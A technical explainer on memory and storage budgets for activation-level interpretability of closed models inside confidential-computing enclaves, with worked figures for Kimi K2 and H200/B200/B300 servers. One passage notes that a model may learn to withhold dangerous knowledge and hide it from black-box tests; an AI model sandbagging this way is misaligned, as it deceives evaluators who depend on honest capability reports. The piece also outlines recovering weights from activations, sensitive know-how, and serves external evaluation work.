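# Memory and storage demands of activation-level interpretability inside secure enclaves

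## Activation-level research and protected GPU environments

Activation-level interpretability is the study of a language model through the numbers it computes between receiving a text and producing an answer. Confidential computing is a family of hardware techniques that let someone run a program on another party's machine without the machine's owner being able to read the program's data. Both are relevant when a researcher outside an AI company wants to study the internals of a model whose weights, the billions of learned numbers that define it, the company keeps secret. The company could load the model into a protected machine, called an enclave, and let the researcher work there. But the researcher's methods can produce terabytes of intermediate data, all of which needs space under the same protection as the weights.

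### What researchers read inside a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. For every token in a text the model looks up a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. An attention block draws in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token's vector by itself. Both blocks add their output to the vector they read. For one token at layer ℓ,

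x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

where a is the attention output and m the feed-forward output. Researchers call this running vector x the residual stream. After the last layer the model turns x into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and picks the next one.

An activation is a vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. A 1,000-token prompt in an 80-layer model produces 80,000 residual-stream vectors, not counting what each layer computes internally. Ordinary serving software immediately overwrites nearly all of them. It keeps only the key-value (KV) cache, which stores attention data for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing it. The software processes the prompt in one pass (prefill), then generates new tokens one at a time (decode).

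Interpretability researchers record activations before they are discarded. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from an activation, such as whether a statement is true. A linear probe computes w·x + b and compares the result with a threshold, so a trained probe consists of only one vector w and one number b. To steer a model, researchers add a chosen vector to the residual stream, replacing x with x + αv, and observe how the answers change. A common choice of v is the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts.

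A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few active units, called features, out of a dictionary much wider than the activation. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the number or total strength of active features, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise. SAEs are often trained on activations from billions of tokens.

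Attribution estimates how much each internal component contributed to a given output. In activation patching, the most direct method, the researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and measures how much the answer changes. An approximation that takes less compute multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the answer with respect to that activation. This gives an estimate for every component at once, but requires holding gradients as well as activations in memory.

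### The case for letting outsiders in

Developers can do all this to their own models whenever they like. Outsiders mostly send prompts and read answers, which the policy literature calls black-box access. White-box access covers the weights and everything computed from them, and grey-box access covers a restricted part of that. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers adopt these three terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous.

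Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argued that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover latent risks. According to the abstract of *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, black-box tests cannot reliably detect suppressed capabilities, covert mechanisms, or hazardous knowledge that the developer has only partly removed. A model that lacks some dangerous knowledge and a model that has learned to withhold it can give the same wrong answer, while their activations may differ. However, the failure of output tests does not by itself show that a probe would do better.

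Developers object that such access gives away trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI also feared in October 2026 that evaluators working on their premises could carry proprietary information to rivals. An enclave addresses part of this concern by technical means.

### What the enclave protects, and from whom

A virtual machine (VM) is a software-defined computer that shares a physical host with others, and the host's operator can normally read its memory. In a confidential VM, the processor prevents this by encrypting the VM's memory with a key that no software can read. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Language models run on GPUs, so those need protection too. In confidential mode (CC mode), a GPU blocks the host from accessing its memory and encrypts the data it exchanges with the confidential VM. Here,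 "enclave" means the confidential VM together with the GPUs attached to it in this mode.

Attestation lets outsiders check all this. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the next layer before handing over control. The processor signs the collected hashes with a key rooted in secrets that the manufacturer burnt into the chip, and NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each of its Blackwell GPUs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) lists what a user should verify in the signed report. The signature must lead back to the chip vendor. The report must contain a random number the user has just supplied, so nobody can replay an old report. The hashes must match software that the user, or someone the user trusts, has rebuilt from public source code.

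Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a sequence in which the model's owner sends the decryption key only after attestation succeeds, and the enclave then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* says this hardware guarantees that breakpoints, traces and counters do not work inside it. Researchers therefore cannot attach a measuring tool to the running model from outside, so the code that copies activations has to be part of the software that both sides have checked.

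Chip makers designed these protections to keep a user's data from the cloud operator, but an evaluation has two users who also keep secrets from each other. The developer hides its weights and often its inference code. McCann-Sayles and Verma, writing for the enclave company Tinfoil, add that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive (*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, 2026). The evaluator hides its test questions, because a developer who saw them could train on them, deliberately or by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements neglect the evaluator's privacy in particular.

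Trask and colleagues handle the problem by having the enclave run only code that both parties have approved. If one party wants to hide part of its code, a checker confirms that the hidden part calls only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network.

Confidential computing can be trusted only to a degree. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, credits it with "significant defence-in-depth" but points to known vulnerabilities and a lack of security certifications. Data can also leak through the software inside an enclave or elsewhere in a provider's operation. Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) describes how a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. The reseller OpenRouter then disconnected three providers,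 apparently including one that runs only enclave-based inference.

### One prompt, from the evaluator's laptop to the GPU and back

Before the evaluator sends a test question, the laptop and the enclave agree on a session key, and the laptop checks attestation reports from both the CPU and the GPU. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a working protocol of this kind. The question then crosses the network and the host as ciphertext. Software inside the confidential VM decrypts it and splits it into tokens. The host still cannot read the plain text, because the processor encrypts whatever it writes to memory.

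The tokens must now reach the GPU, which in the usual set-up cannot read the confidential VM's private memory. The driver encrypts them again and places them in a bounce buffer, a stretch of shared memory outside the protected memory of both the VM and the GPU. The GPU then fetches and decrypts them. This adds almost no delay for a few hundred token IDs, but the transfer speed becomes a real limit when activations must pass through the buffer in bulk.

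The GPU runs the model on unencrypted data, but descriptions of how it protects data in memory differ slightly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the data there as encrypted, while MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* states only that the chip keeps any sensitive data it does not encrypt in an area that outsiders cannot freely reach. In both descriptions, the operator cannot access the data, but the model's own software, including any research tool built into it, can read activations unencrypted. If the model spans several GPUs, its activations also travel between them. On NVIDIA's HGX B200 and B300 machines, the links encrypt that traffic for up to eight GPUs.

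The answer returns by the same route. Software inside the enclave encrypts all data before it is saved to disk, using keys that exist only in protected memory. On an ordinary server, the prompt, the answer, the KV cache and the weights are all unencrypted in host memory and on the links between chips.

### Why activations cannot simply leave

Both parties have reason to refuse if a researcher who is short of space wants to copy a few billion activations to a cheaper machine, even though an activation looks like a harmless list of numbers.

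The evaluator's reason is that activations reveal the prompt. In many models, a token's residual-stream vector before the first layer is exactly that token's entry in the embedding table, so anyone who has the table, as the developer does, can recover the text by matching vectors to entries. Higher layers mix in context, which makes matching harder, but their activations still hold a great deal of information about the text, which probes rely on. Someone who can train a probe to detect a topic from an activation can try to train a decoder to recover the words.

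The developer protects activations because they reveal information about the model. The length of a residual-stream vector is the model's width, and the number of distinct sets of vectors gives the number of layers. Closed developers often publish neither. Larger collections can also expose the weights. A purely linear step inside a layer computes y = Wx, where x has length d. Someone who collects d linearly independent inputs as the columns of a matrix X, and the matching outputs as the columns of Y, can recover the weight matrix as W = YX⁻¹. At a width of 8,192, this could take as few as 8,192 tokens, about the length of a long report. Rounding errors, nonlinear steps and missing intermediate values make a real attack harder. However, a dataset for training an SAE contains many thousands of times more tokens than this calculation requires, and a rival could also use it to train an imitation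 without recovering any weight exactly.

Only small results, such as a probe's accuracy, can leave the enclave, subject to egress control (the rules and checks on outgoing data). Everything else, including the raw data, takes up GPU memory, host memory or disk inside the enclave.

### How far practice has come

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, reported an early trial it ran in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, which had long been public, and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for the model and test set. *Attestable Audits* (2025) described a prototype that ran benchmarks in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and published signed results.

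*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced Google DeepMind's pilot, the first trial with real secrets on both sides. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on reserve prompts that the benchmark consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. The prompts covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second private set about harmful content in Singapore's context. The tests ran on a Google Cloud confidential VM with Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, and OpenMined's PySyft software managed the submission and approval of code.

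The evaluators could not see the weights, and according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. The technical report by Trask and colleagues is slightly inconsistent about what the evaluators received. Its overview diagram shows only aggregate metrics leaving the enclave, but its account of the experiment describes AVERI staff decrypting and judging the outputs themselves. Either way, the evaluators worked with text. The report describes no access to activations, although its introduction lists activation probing and steering among the reasons some evaluators ask for weights.

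The pilot also fell short of its own design in ways that matter for deeper access. Gemini's inference code uses proprietary components that the team could not replace with open-source ones, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. Google owned the model, operated the cloud, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation report, so the evaluators' secrecy from Google rested partly on trust in Google. CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI*, an outside test of the same family of Google machines, found that the basic isolation and attestation worked as intended but also found security shortcomings. The report's figure of less than 5% overhead in speed comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from the pilot.

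The pilot left a gap between protected computing and research on model internals, and activity in both areas grew between August and December 2026. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, which protects customers' prompts but gives researchers no new data. On 16 November it also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse model internals, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire is placing researchers inside OpenAI, so its access relies on personal trust rather than an attested machine.

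The closest thing to activation research inside an enclave is a test in which the policy group Pour Demain captured activations from GLM-5.1 on Tinfoil's platform. The test shows that the tools run, but only on a model whose weights were already public. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the underlying confidential hardware as ready for production, and the layer that would expose internal signals to an evaluator as a concrete design that still needs to be built and tested.

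## How many bytes activations take

A researcher can calculate how much space a set of activations needs before running the model. If T is the number of tokens, L the number of layers captured, d the width of each vector and b the number of bytes per number, then

bytes = T × L × d × b.

This counts one vector per token per layer, usually the residual stream. Capturing the attention and feed-forward outputs as well triples the total if all three vectors are equally wide. T includes both prompt and generated tokens. Large models mostly compute activations as 16-bit numbers, so b is usually 2.

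Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, can stand in for closed models because its dimensions are public and Goodfire has reported collecting a large set of activations from it.

### Kimi K2 Thinking as a worked example

The developer's model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, lists 61 layers and a width of 7,168, and NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking* (2025) gives the same figures. At two bytes per value, one residual-stream vector takes 7,168 × 2 = 14,336 bytes. Capturing it at all 61 layers takes 874,496 bytes per token.

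The text takes up far less space than its activations. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which describes 256 SAEs for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, reports 2 bytes per token of text and about 8,000 bytes per activation, a 4,096-fold increase. Kimi K2 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, too many for a two-byte number, so each token ID would normally take four bytes. One layer of activations is then 3,584 times as large as the text, and all 61 layers are about 219,000 times as large.

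In Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the company describes capturing one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking over 3 billion tokens, which it puts at roughly half of English Wikipedia. The token IDs would fit in 12 GB. The formula gives

3,000,000,000 × 1 × 7,168 × 2 bytes ≈ 43 TB

for the one layer, and about 2.6 PB for all 61. Goodfire reports about 33 TB on disk after compression, or 11,000 bytes per token. If the activations started out as 16-bit numbers, compression removed about 23% of the volume and left 12.3 bits per number. Goodfire names neither the number format nor the compression method, so that saving is an inference.

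Goodfire processed 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-GPU node, and ten nodes took about six hours to collect all the activations. At that speed, a node produces about 200 MB of uncompressed activations per second for one layer, or would produce about 12 GB per second for all 61 layers. The node would have to move that data out of GPU memory at the same rate.

The formula also assumes that the software saves each vector once. Goodfire splits Kimi K2 across eight GPUs, which compute parts of each layer separately. Each GPU has only a partial vector until the results are merged, which gives all eight the same complete vector. Software that saved every copy would write 344 TB instead of 43 TB. Goodfire captures the residual stream after the merge, so it does not have to reassemble the vectors.

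### Volumes that research teams have stored

Small experiments need little storage. The baseline SAEs in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used activations for about 50 million tokens from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model with a width of 2,304. Storing those activations at 16 bits per value takes about 230 GB, which fits on one ordinary drive.

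A small model can produce a lot of data if researchers run enough text through it. According to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), the company had 100 TB of SAE training data by the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, its 2023 study of a one-layer model with 512 neurons. The data consisted of 100 billion points of 1 KB each, the size of 512 numbers at 16 bits. This is more than twice the uncompressed size of the Kimi K2 harvest because there were 33 times as many data points.

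The largest published volumes come from Google DeepMind, which trained and released SAEs for its open Gemma models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) saved about 20 PiB of activations from Gemma 2 (about 22.5 PB; a pebibyte, PiB, is 2⁵⁰ bytes). They captured the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream in every layer of the 2B and 9B models.

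The figures from Lieberum and colleagues can be used to check the formula. The paper puts the activations for 8 billion tokens, at one site and layer of the 9B model, at about 100 TiB in 32-bit numbers. That model has three sites in each of its 42 layers, so the full set takes about 12.3 PiB. The 2B model has a width of 2,304, so each site and layer takes 67 TiB, and three sites in each of its 26 layers take 5.1 PiB. The total of 17.4 PiB agrees with the 17 PiB that the paper reports for both models. The rest of the 20 PiB came from SAEs trained on 16 billion tokens, a few layers of the 27B model, and a reserve of extra tokens.

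For the next version, released in December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports approximately 110 PB, almost five times as much. It describes this as the data stored to produce the release, so the total may include more than activations. The release's wider scope explains much of the growth. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in the technical paper *Gemma Scope 2*, covered every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and again trained SAEs at three sites per layer. They also trained transcoders, which predict a feed-forward block's output from its input, and this input is a fourth vector to capture in each layer.

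A cross-layer transcoder is trained on the feed-forward inputs and outputs of every layer for the same token, so a researcher cannot save space by capturing different layers on different texts. McDougall and colleagues trained these transcoders only for the two smallest models. For Kimi K2, a single training example, which covers one token, would take about 1.7 MB.

### Attention patterns, experts and gradients

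Residual-stream data grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Attention patterns grow with the square of the prompt length, because each attention head computes a weight for every pair of tokens. A layer with H heads and a prompt of n tokens produces H × n² weights. Kimi K2 has 64 heads, so for a prompt of 8,192 tokens one layer takes

64 × 8,192² × 2 bytes ≈ 8.6 GB,

while the residual stream at the same layer takes 117 MB. Across all 61 layers, the patterns for this one prompt take about 524 GB. Tokens can only attend to themselves and earlier tokens, so nearly half of the entries are zero, and a researcher who leaves them out halves these figures.

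Attention patterns take more space than the residual stream once n exceeds d/H, which for Kimi K2 is 112 tokens, or about a paragraph. At the model's full context of 256K tokens, they would take 8.8 TB per layer. Saving complete patterns for long prompts is therefore rarely practical, and researchers would do better to save only a few heads or the largest attention weights.

Newer architectures reduce this problem. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, uses full attention in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use linear attention, which summarises earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. With 96 heads, the attention patterns for an 8,192-token prompt take about 309 GB, less than in Kimi K2 even though K3 is larger. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters in which each token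 attends to only 2,048 positions. A stored pattern therefore grows in proportion to prompt length, but the researcher must also record which positions each token attends to.

K3's residual stream, however, takes more space than K2's because it has the same width but more layers (93), so 3 billion tokens come to about 4 PB. K3's layers can also take input directly from the residual streams of earlier layers. Saving only the residual stream after layer 30 would therefore miss some of the input to later layers, whereas in K2 it would capture all of it.

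Activations inside the feed-forward blocks are also larger than the residual stream. In nearly every layer of Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router picks eight of 384 feed-forward blocks, or experts, for each token. Every token also uses one shared expert, and each expert has an internal width of 2,048. Saving these internal values takes 9 × 2,048 × 2 = 36,864 bytes per token per layer, about 2.6 times the residual stream. For 3 billion tokens and the 60 layers with experts, the total is 6.6 PB. Saving only which experts the router picked and how heavily it weighted them takes 32 bytes per token per layer.

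Gradients have the same shape as their activations, so keeping them at the same precision doubles the volume. Approximate attribution on a pair of prompts needs activations from both runs and gradients from one. For two 8,192-token prompts and all 61 layers of Kimi K2, the residual streams and their gradients come to about 21 GB. The backward pass also needs values from inside each layer, and the expert activations alone add about 18 GB unless the software recomputes them. Most of this has to fit in memory but never has to go to disk. The final attribution scores take up only about 2 MB, with one number per token and layer.

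### Ways to store less

Capturing activations for fewer tokens can save the most space. Many probes need only one vector per text. The probing tests in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, for example, use the final token of texts up to 1,024 tokens long, which cuts the volume by up to a factor of 1,024. Training an SAE takes far more tokens than training a probe, so the choice of layers matters more there. McDougall and colleagues trained their crosscoders, a variant of the SAE that learns from several layers at once, on only four layers, at roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth. Four layers of Kimi K2 over 3 billion tokens take 172 TB, compared with 2.6 PB for all layers. However, a researcher who later needs a different layer has to run all the text again.

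Storing activations at lower precision also saves space. Lieberum and colleagues stored 32-bit numbers, but if a model computes in 16 bits, the wider format adds only zeros. They also tested their trained SAEs in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers the same range as 32-bit numbers with fewer digits, and saw a negligible loss of quality. He and colleagues cited that test when they used bfloat16 throughout, but it did not cover training, and Lieberum and colleagues list how far one can reduce precision in training as an open question. The better evidence for 16-bit storage is that He and colleagues trained all 256 of their SAEs on bfloat16 activations.

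Going below 16 bits is riskier. Eight-bit numbers would cut one layer of the Kimi K2 data to 21.5 TB, and four-bit numbers to about 11 TB. These formats usually divide a vector into blocks and store one scale for each block, so a few very large values, known as massive activations, can make the other values in a block inaccurate. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* identifies such values as a source of error in 8-bit and 4-bit formats because they inflate the scale. A common 4-bit format can represent magnitudes up to 6, and its smallest step above zero is 0.5. If the largest value in a block is 600, the scale must be 100, and every value with a magnitude below 25 rounds to zero. An SAE trained on such data could miss the weak signals that the researcher is looking for. Kimi K2 stores many of its weights as 4-bit numbers, but this does not make its residual stream smaller.

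Lossless compression is safer because it restores every number exactly. A bfloat16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits, which set its rough size, and seven fraction bits. Within a layer, most exponents take one of a few values, so a compressor can shorten them, but the other bits look nearly random. Goodfire's 12.3 bits per number is consistent with shortening the exponent to about four bits and leaving the other eight bits unchanged. Software inside an enclave has to compress the data before encrypting it, because encrypted data looks random and does not shrink.

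If an SAE for the layer already exists, the researcher can save its active features instead of the vector. With a four-byte index and a two-byte strength for each feature, 64 active features take 384 bytes per token, about 37 times less than the vector. For 3 billion tokens, this reduces storage from 43 TB to 1.2 TB. Having 64 active features is realistic for smaller models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends that most users choose SAEs with 30 to 60 active features out of 262,000, and He et al. used 50. A trillion-parameter model may need more, but 150 features would still take only 900 bytes per token.

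Storing SAE features instead of full vectors has two drawbacks. Somebody must first train the SAE on the full vectors. The features also do not rebuild the vectors exactly, so a researcher who has deleted the vectors cannot recover what the SAE missed. When He et al. replaced the activations at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B with an SAE's reconstruction, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.162.

Researchers can also keep only the text and recompute activations when needed. He and colleagues did this with a buffer in memory, which they refilled by running the language model again whenever the SAE had used half of it. By their estimate, this avoided saving about 2 TB of activations in advance, but it repeats work whenever several SAEs need the same layer. Lieberum and colleagues instead stored activations, having calculated that keeping them for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times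 less than generating them once more. They expected recomputation to be better where disk space has a hard limit or disks are slow. An enclave with a fixed amount of protected storage could easily meet the first condition. Recomputation also requires continued access to the model, which an outside researcher may lose when the evaluation ends.

### From one audit to a full set of SAEs

The table applies the formula to projects of increasing size. The Kimi K2 figures are for uncompressed 16-bit numbers, and the audit has 5,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each. In the row with reasoning, the model also writes 10,000 tokens per prompt before it answers, which multiplies the volume by eleven. The estimate for the full suite follows the design of the first Gemma Scope, with 8 billion tokens and three sites per layer, and treats all three vectors as equally wide.

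| Project | Data kept | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of Kimi K2, last prompt token only | Residual stream, 61 layers | 4.4 GB |
| Audit of Kimi K2, all prompt tokens | Residual stream, 1 layer | 72 GB |
| Audit of Kimi K2, all prompt tokens | Residual stream, 61 layers | 4.4 TB |
| Audit of Kimi K2, all prompt tokens | Attention patterns, 61 layers | 39 TB |
| Audit of Kimi K2, prompts and reasoning | Residual stream, 61 layers | 48 TB |
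| 3 billion tokens of Kimi K2, SAE already trained | 64 features per token, 1 layer | 1.2 TB |
| SAE training on Kimi K2, 3 billion tokens | Residual stream, 1 layer | 43 TB (about 33 TB compressed, as Goodfire reports) |
| SAE training on Kimi K2, 3 billion tokens | Residual stream, 4 layers | 172 TB |
| SAE training on Kimi K2, 3 billion tokens | Residual stream, 61 layers | 2.6 PB |
| Full SAE suite for Kimi K2, 8 billion tokens | 3 sites, 61 layers | 21 PB |
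| Gemma Scope, reported by Lieberum and colleagues | Mainly 3 sites, all layers of two models, 32-bit | About 22.5 PB |
| Gemma Scope 2, reported by Google DeepMind | All data stored for five models | About 110 PB |

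## How much GPU memory is left for research

Captured activations start out in GPU memory, where they compete for space with the model itself. The space left for research on each GPU, the headroom, is

headroom = M − W/N − K − S − R,

where M is the memory of one GPU, W the size of the weights, N the number of GPUs that share them, K the GPU's part of the KV cache, S the working space for intermediate results, and R the amount that confidential mode reserves. Probes, SAEs and capture buffers all have to fit in the headroom.

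### A 744-billion-parameter model on eight H200s

An NVIDIA H200 has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB. At 8 bits per weight, a model with 744 billion parameters takes 744 GB, or 93 GB per GPU, which leaves 48 GB on each. The real total is slightly higher, because 8-bit formats also store scales and developers often keep some layers at higher precision. At 16 bits the weights take 1,488 GB, 360 GB more than the server has.

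The KV cache takes part of the 48 GB. Suppose the model has the same 61 layers and width of 7,168 as Kimi K2, and that for each token every layer stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, one token takes

61 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 250 KB.

A batch of 32 prompts with 8,192 tokens each then needs 65.5 GB for the key-value cache, or 8.2 GB per GPU if the GPUs share the cache evenly. Some attention designs compress the keys and values and need much less. A researcher who only collects activations from existing texts can discard each text's cache as soon as the model has processed that text.

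Serving software often reserves far more memory for the cache than this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that frameworks size the cache as a fraction of the available memory. In one of its tests, a 120-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights occupied about 156 GB of a B200's 183 GB after loading. The weights account for only 60 GB or a little more, so most of the rest was probably cache. A researcher has to lower the fraction before starting the model, or there may be no room for a capture buffer.

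Confidential mode uses very little GPU memory. In the same benchmark, the driver reserved 700 MB on a B200 at startup for data that it moves into protected GPU memory. This is 0.4% of the GPU's memory and does not grow with the workload. The budget below assumes that an H200 needs the same.

A linear probe for this model takes about 14 KB, so even thousands of them use negligible memory. SAEs are much larger because they need an encoder and a decoder, each with one vector per feature. With 262,144 features, an SAE has 2 × 7,168 × 262,144 ≈ 3.8 billion weights and takes 7.5 GB at 16 bits, or 0.9 GB per GPU when split across eight GPUs. Loading one SAE for each of the 61 layers would take 458 GB, more than the 384 GB the server has left after loading the model's weights.

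| Use of one H200 | Size |
|---|---|
| Total memory | 141 GB |
| Model weights at 8 bits | 93 GB |
| KV cache, 32 prompts of 8,192 tokens | 8.2 GB |
| Working space (assumed) | 8 GB |
| Confidential-mode reservation (as on a B200) | 0.7 GB |
| One SAE, split across eight GPUs | 0.9 GB |
| Left for captured activations | 30.2 GB |

The working space is the least certain entry. It covers temporary results, software libraries and buffers for communication between GPUs, and grows with the number of tokens the model processes at once. A researcher should measure it with the actual model and batch size.

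The last row totals about 242 GB across eight GPUs. That holds one layer's residual stream for 16.9 million tokens, or all 61 layers for 276,000 tokens, which is just enough for the batch of 32 prompts. Without any KV cache, working space or SAE, the full 48 GB per GPU would hold 26.8 million tokens for one layer or 439,000 for all 61. These figures assume that each GPU saves a different share of the vectors. If all eight save the same full copy, the capacity drops to an eighth.

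At the 14,000 tokens per second that Goodfire reported for Kimi K2, the buffer would fill in about 20 minutes when storing activations from one layer, or about 20 seconds when storing them from all 61. Training an SAE on 3 billion tokens from one layer would require filling and emptying the buffer 178 times. The buffer could not hold Kimi K2's complete attention patterns for even one 8,192-token prompt.

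Newer GPUs leave more room. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, observed 267 GiB of memory on each B300, which is 287 GB in the decimal units used here. The next table shows how much memory the same 744-billion-parameter model would leave on each GPU in an eight-GPU server, before subtracting the KV cache and anything else held in memory.

| GPU | Memory | Left with 8-bit weights | Left with 16-bit weights |
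|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 141 GB | 48 GB | Does not fit |
| B200 | 183 GB | 90 GB | No usable space |
| B300 | 287 GB | 194 GB | 101 GB |

A larger model can use up the spare memory. A trillion parameters at 8 bits would leave only 16 GB on each H200, less than the cache, working space and reservation in the example require.

### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

The GPUs in these tables use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. The B200 benchmark describes the data there as encrypted, but its tests measured speed, not security. NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), is also loosely worded where it mentions keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories". In its step-by-step account of data transfer, however, the GPU decrypts incoming data before processing it.

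NVIDIA's release notes for its confidential-computing software (2025) state that the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips sit outside the GPU package, encrypts traffic to and from that memory. The entries for Hopper GPUs and the B200 contain no such statement, which suggests that these GPUs don't encrypt that traffic. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026), an independent examination, supports this reading for the H100. It reports that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on them, and that a firewall keeps the host out.

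In confidential mode, HBM is access-controlled but not encrypted. The evidence for this is direct for the H100. For the B200 and B300, it comes from NVIDIA's wording and from Yin and Wang, who cite Gu and colleagues for the design. Someone who could open the package and probe the memory would find unencrypted weights and activations. Gu and colleagues describe such an attack as technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip, and say the protection isn't meant to stop it.

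The firewall also blocks the GPU's compute units from unprotected memory once they have accessed protected memory, and any attempt to access it triggers a fault. Research code therefore cannot gain space by putting a capture buffer in unprotected GPU memory. Data can leave the protected region only through dedicated copy hardware, which encrypts it on the way out. A reset wipes the region and destroys the keys, so researchers must move out any activations they want to keep before the session ends.

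Without encryption, GPU memory should run at nearly full speed in confidential mode. Yin and Wang repeatedly accessed 1 GiB of data on a B300 and measured 2,879 GB/s in confidential mode and 3,156 GB/s outside it, a loss of about 9%. This was a single run, and they caution against reading much into small differences from their single runs. They also found that a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications took only 0.12% longer in confidential mode. On a B200, the earlier benchmark found that serving a model on one GPU was less than 1% slower once the software was correctly patched. Memory speed limits much of text generation, so a consistent 9% loss should have shown up in that test. For planning, 9% is best treated as a cautious allowance.

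### How many GPUs one enclave can hold

The eight-GPU budget only works if one confidential VM can use all eight GPUs, which depends on the hardware and its mode.

In single-GPU mode, each confidential VM gets one GPU. Both Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and the newer Blackwell generation support this mode. A server can run several such VMs, but their GPUs cannot exchange data directly. One H100 was enough for the small Gemini model in Google DeepMind's pilot. The 744-billion-parameter model would need 372 GB even at 4 bits per weight, which is more than any of these GPUs can hold.

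For larger models, Hopper has a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to one VM. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, the mode works only on air-cooled eight-GPU servers. NVIDIA lists H200 systems among the supported hardware, so the worked example needs this mode.

Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not between GPUs. When several GPUs compute parts of the same layer, activations cross the links between them unencrypted. Other customers can't access these links, because they belong to one VM for as long as it runs, but someone who can physically tap them could read the activations. This may still be acceptable to a developer mainly concerned with protecting its weights, because the weights normally stay where the software loaded them instead of crossing the links.

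In the August 2025 software, the mode did not support NVIDIA's profiling tools, so researchers could not use them to find out why a capture job was slow. It also could not replace its encryption keys during a session, so researchers who wanted new keys had to shut down the VM, start another and reload the model.

Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs in hardware, and a confidential VM can now have one, two, four or eight GPUs. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes still allowed only one B200 per VM, a limit they listed as temporary. Later, a user in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* reported working eight-GPU B200 systems with a newer driver. In the 2026 benchmark, models with 229 and 397 billion parameters ran confidentially on B200 servers, using up to eight GPUs.

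On a B300 server, Yin and Wang found 15 possible GPU groups: one group of eight, two groups of four, four pairs, and eight single GPUs. An operator can assign only these fixed groups. Two GPUs in one confidential VM exchanged data at 510 GB/s, and two such VMs ran at the same time, each with only its own GPUs visible. Yin and Wang also started VMs with four GPUs but did not get to run a computation on them, and a software bug prevented an eight-GPU test before their access to the machine ended.

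A group of four B300s could hold the 744-billion-parameter model at 8 bits and leave 101 GB free on each GPU. The other four could then belong to a second enclave, for example one that trains SAEs. But data would have to travel between the two enclaves through the CPU, because the fast GPU links do not connect separate tenants.

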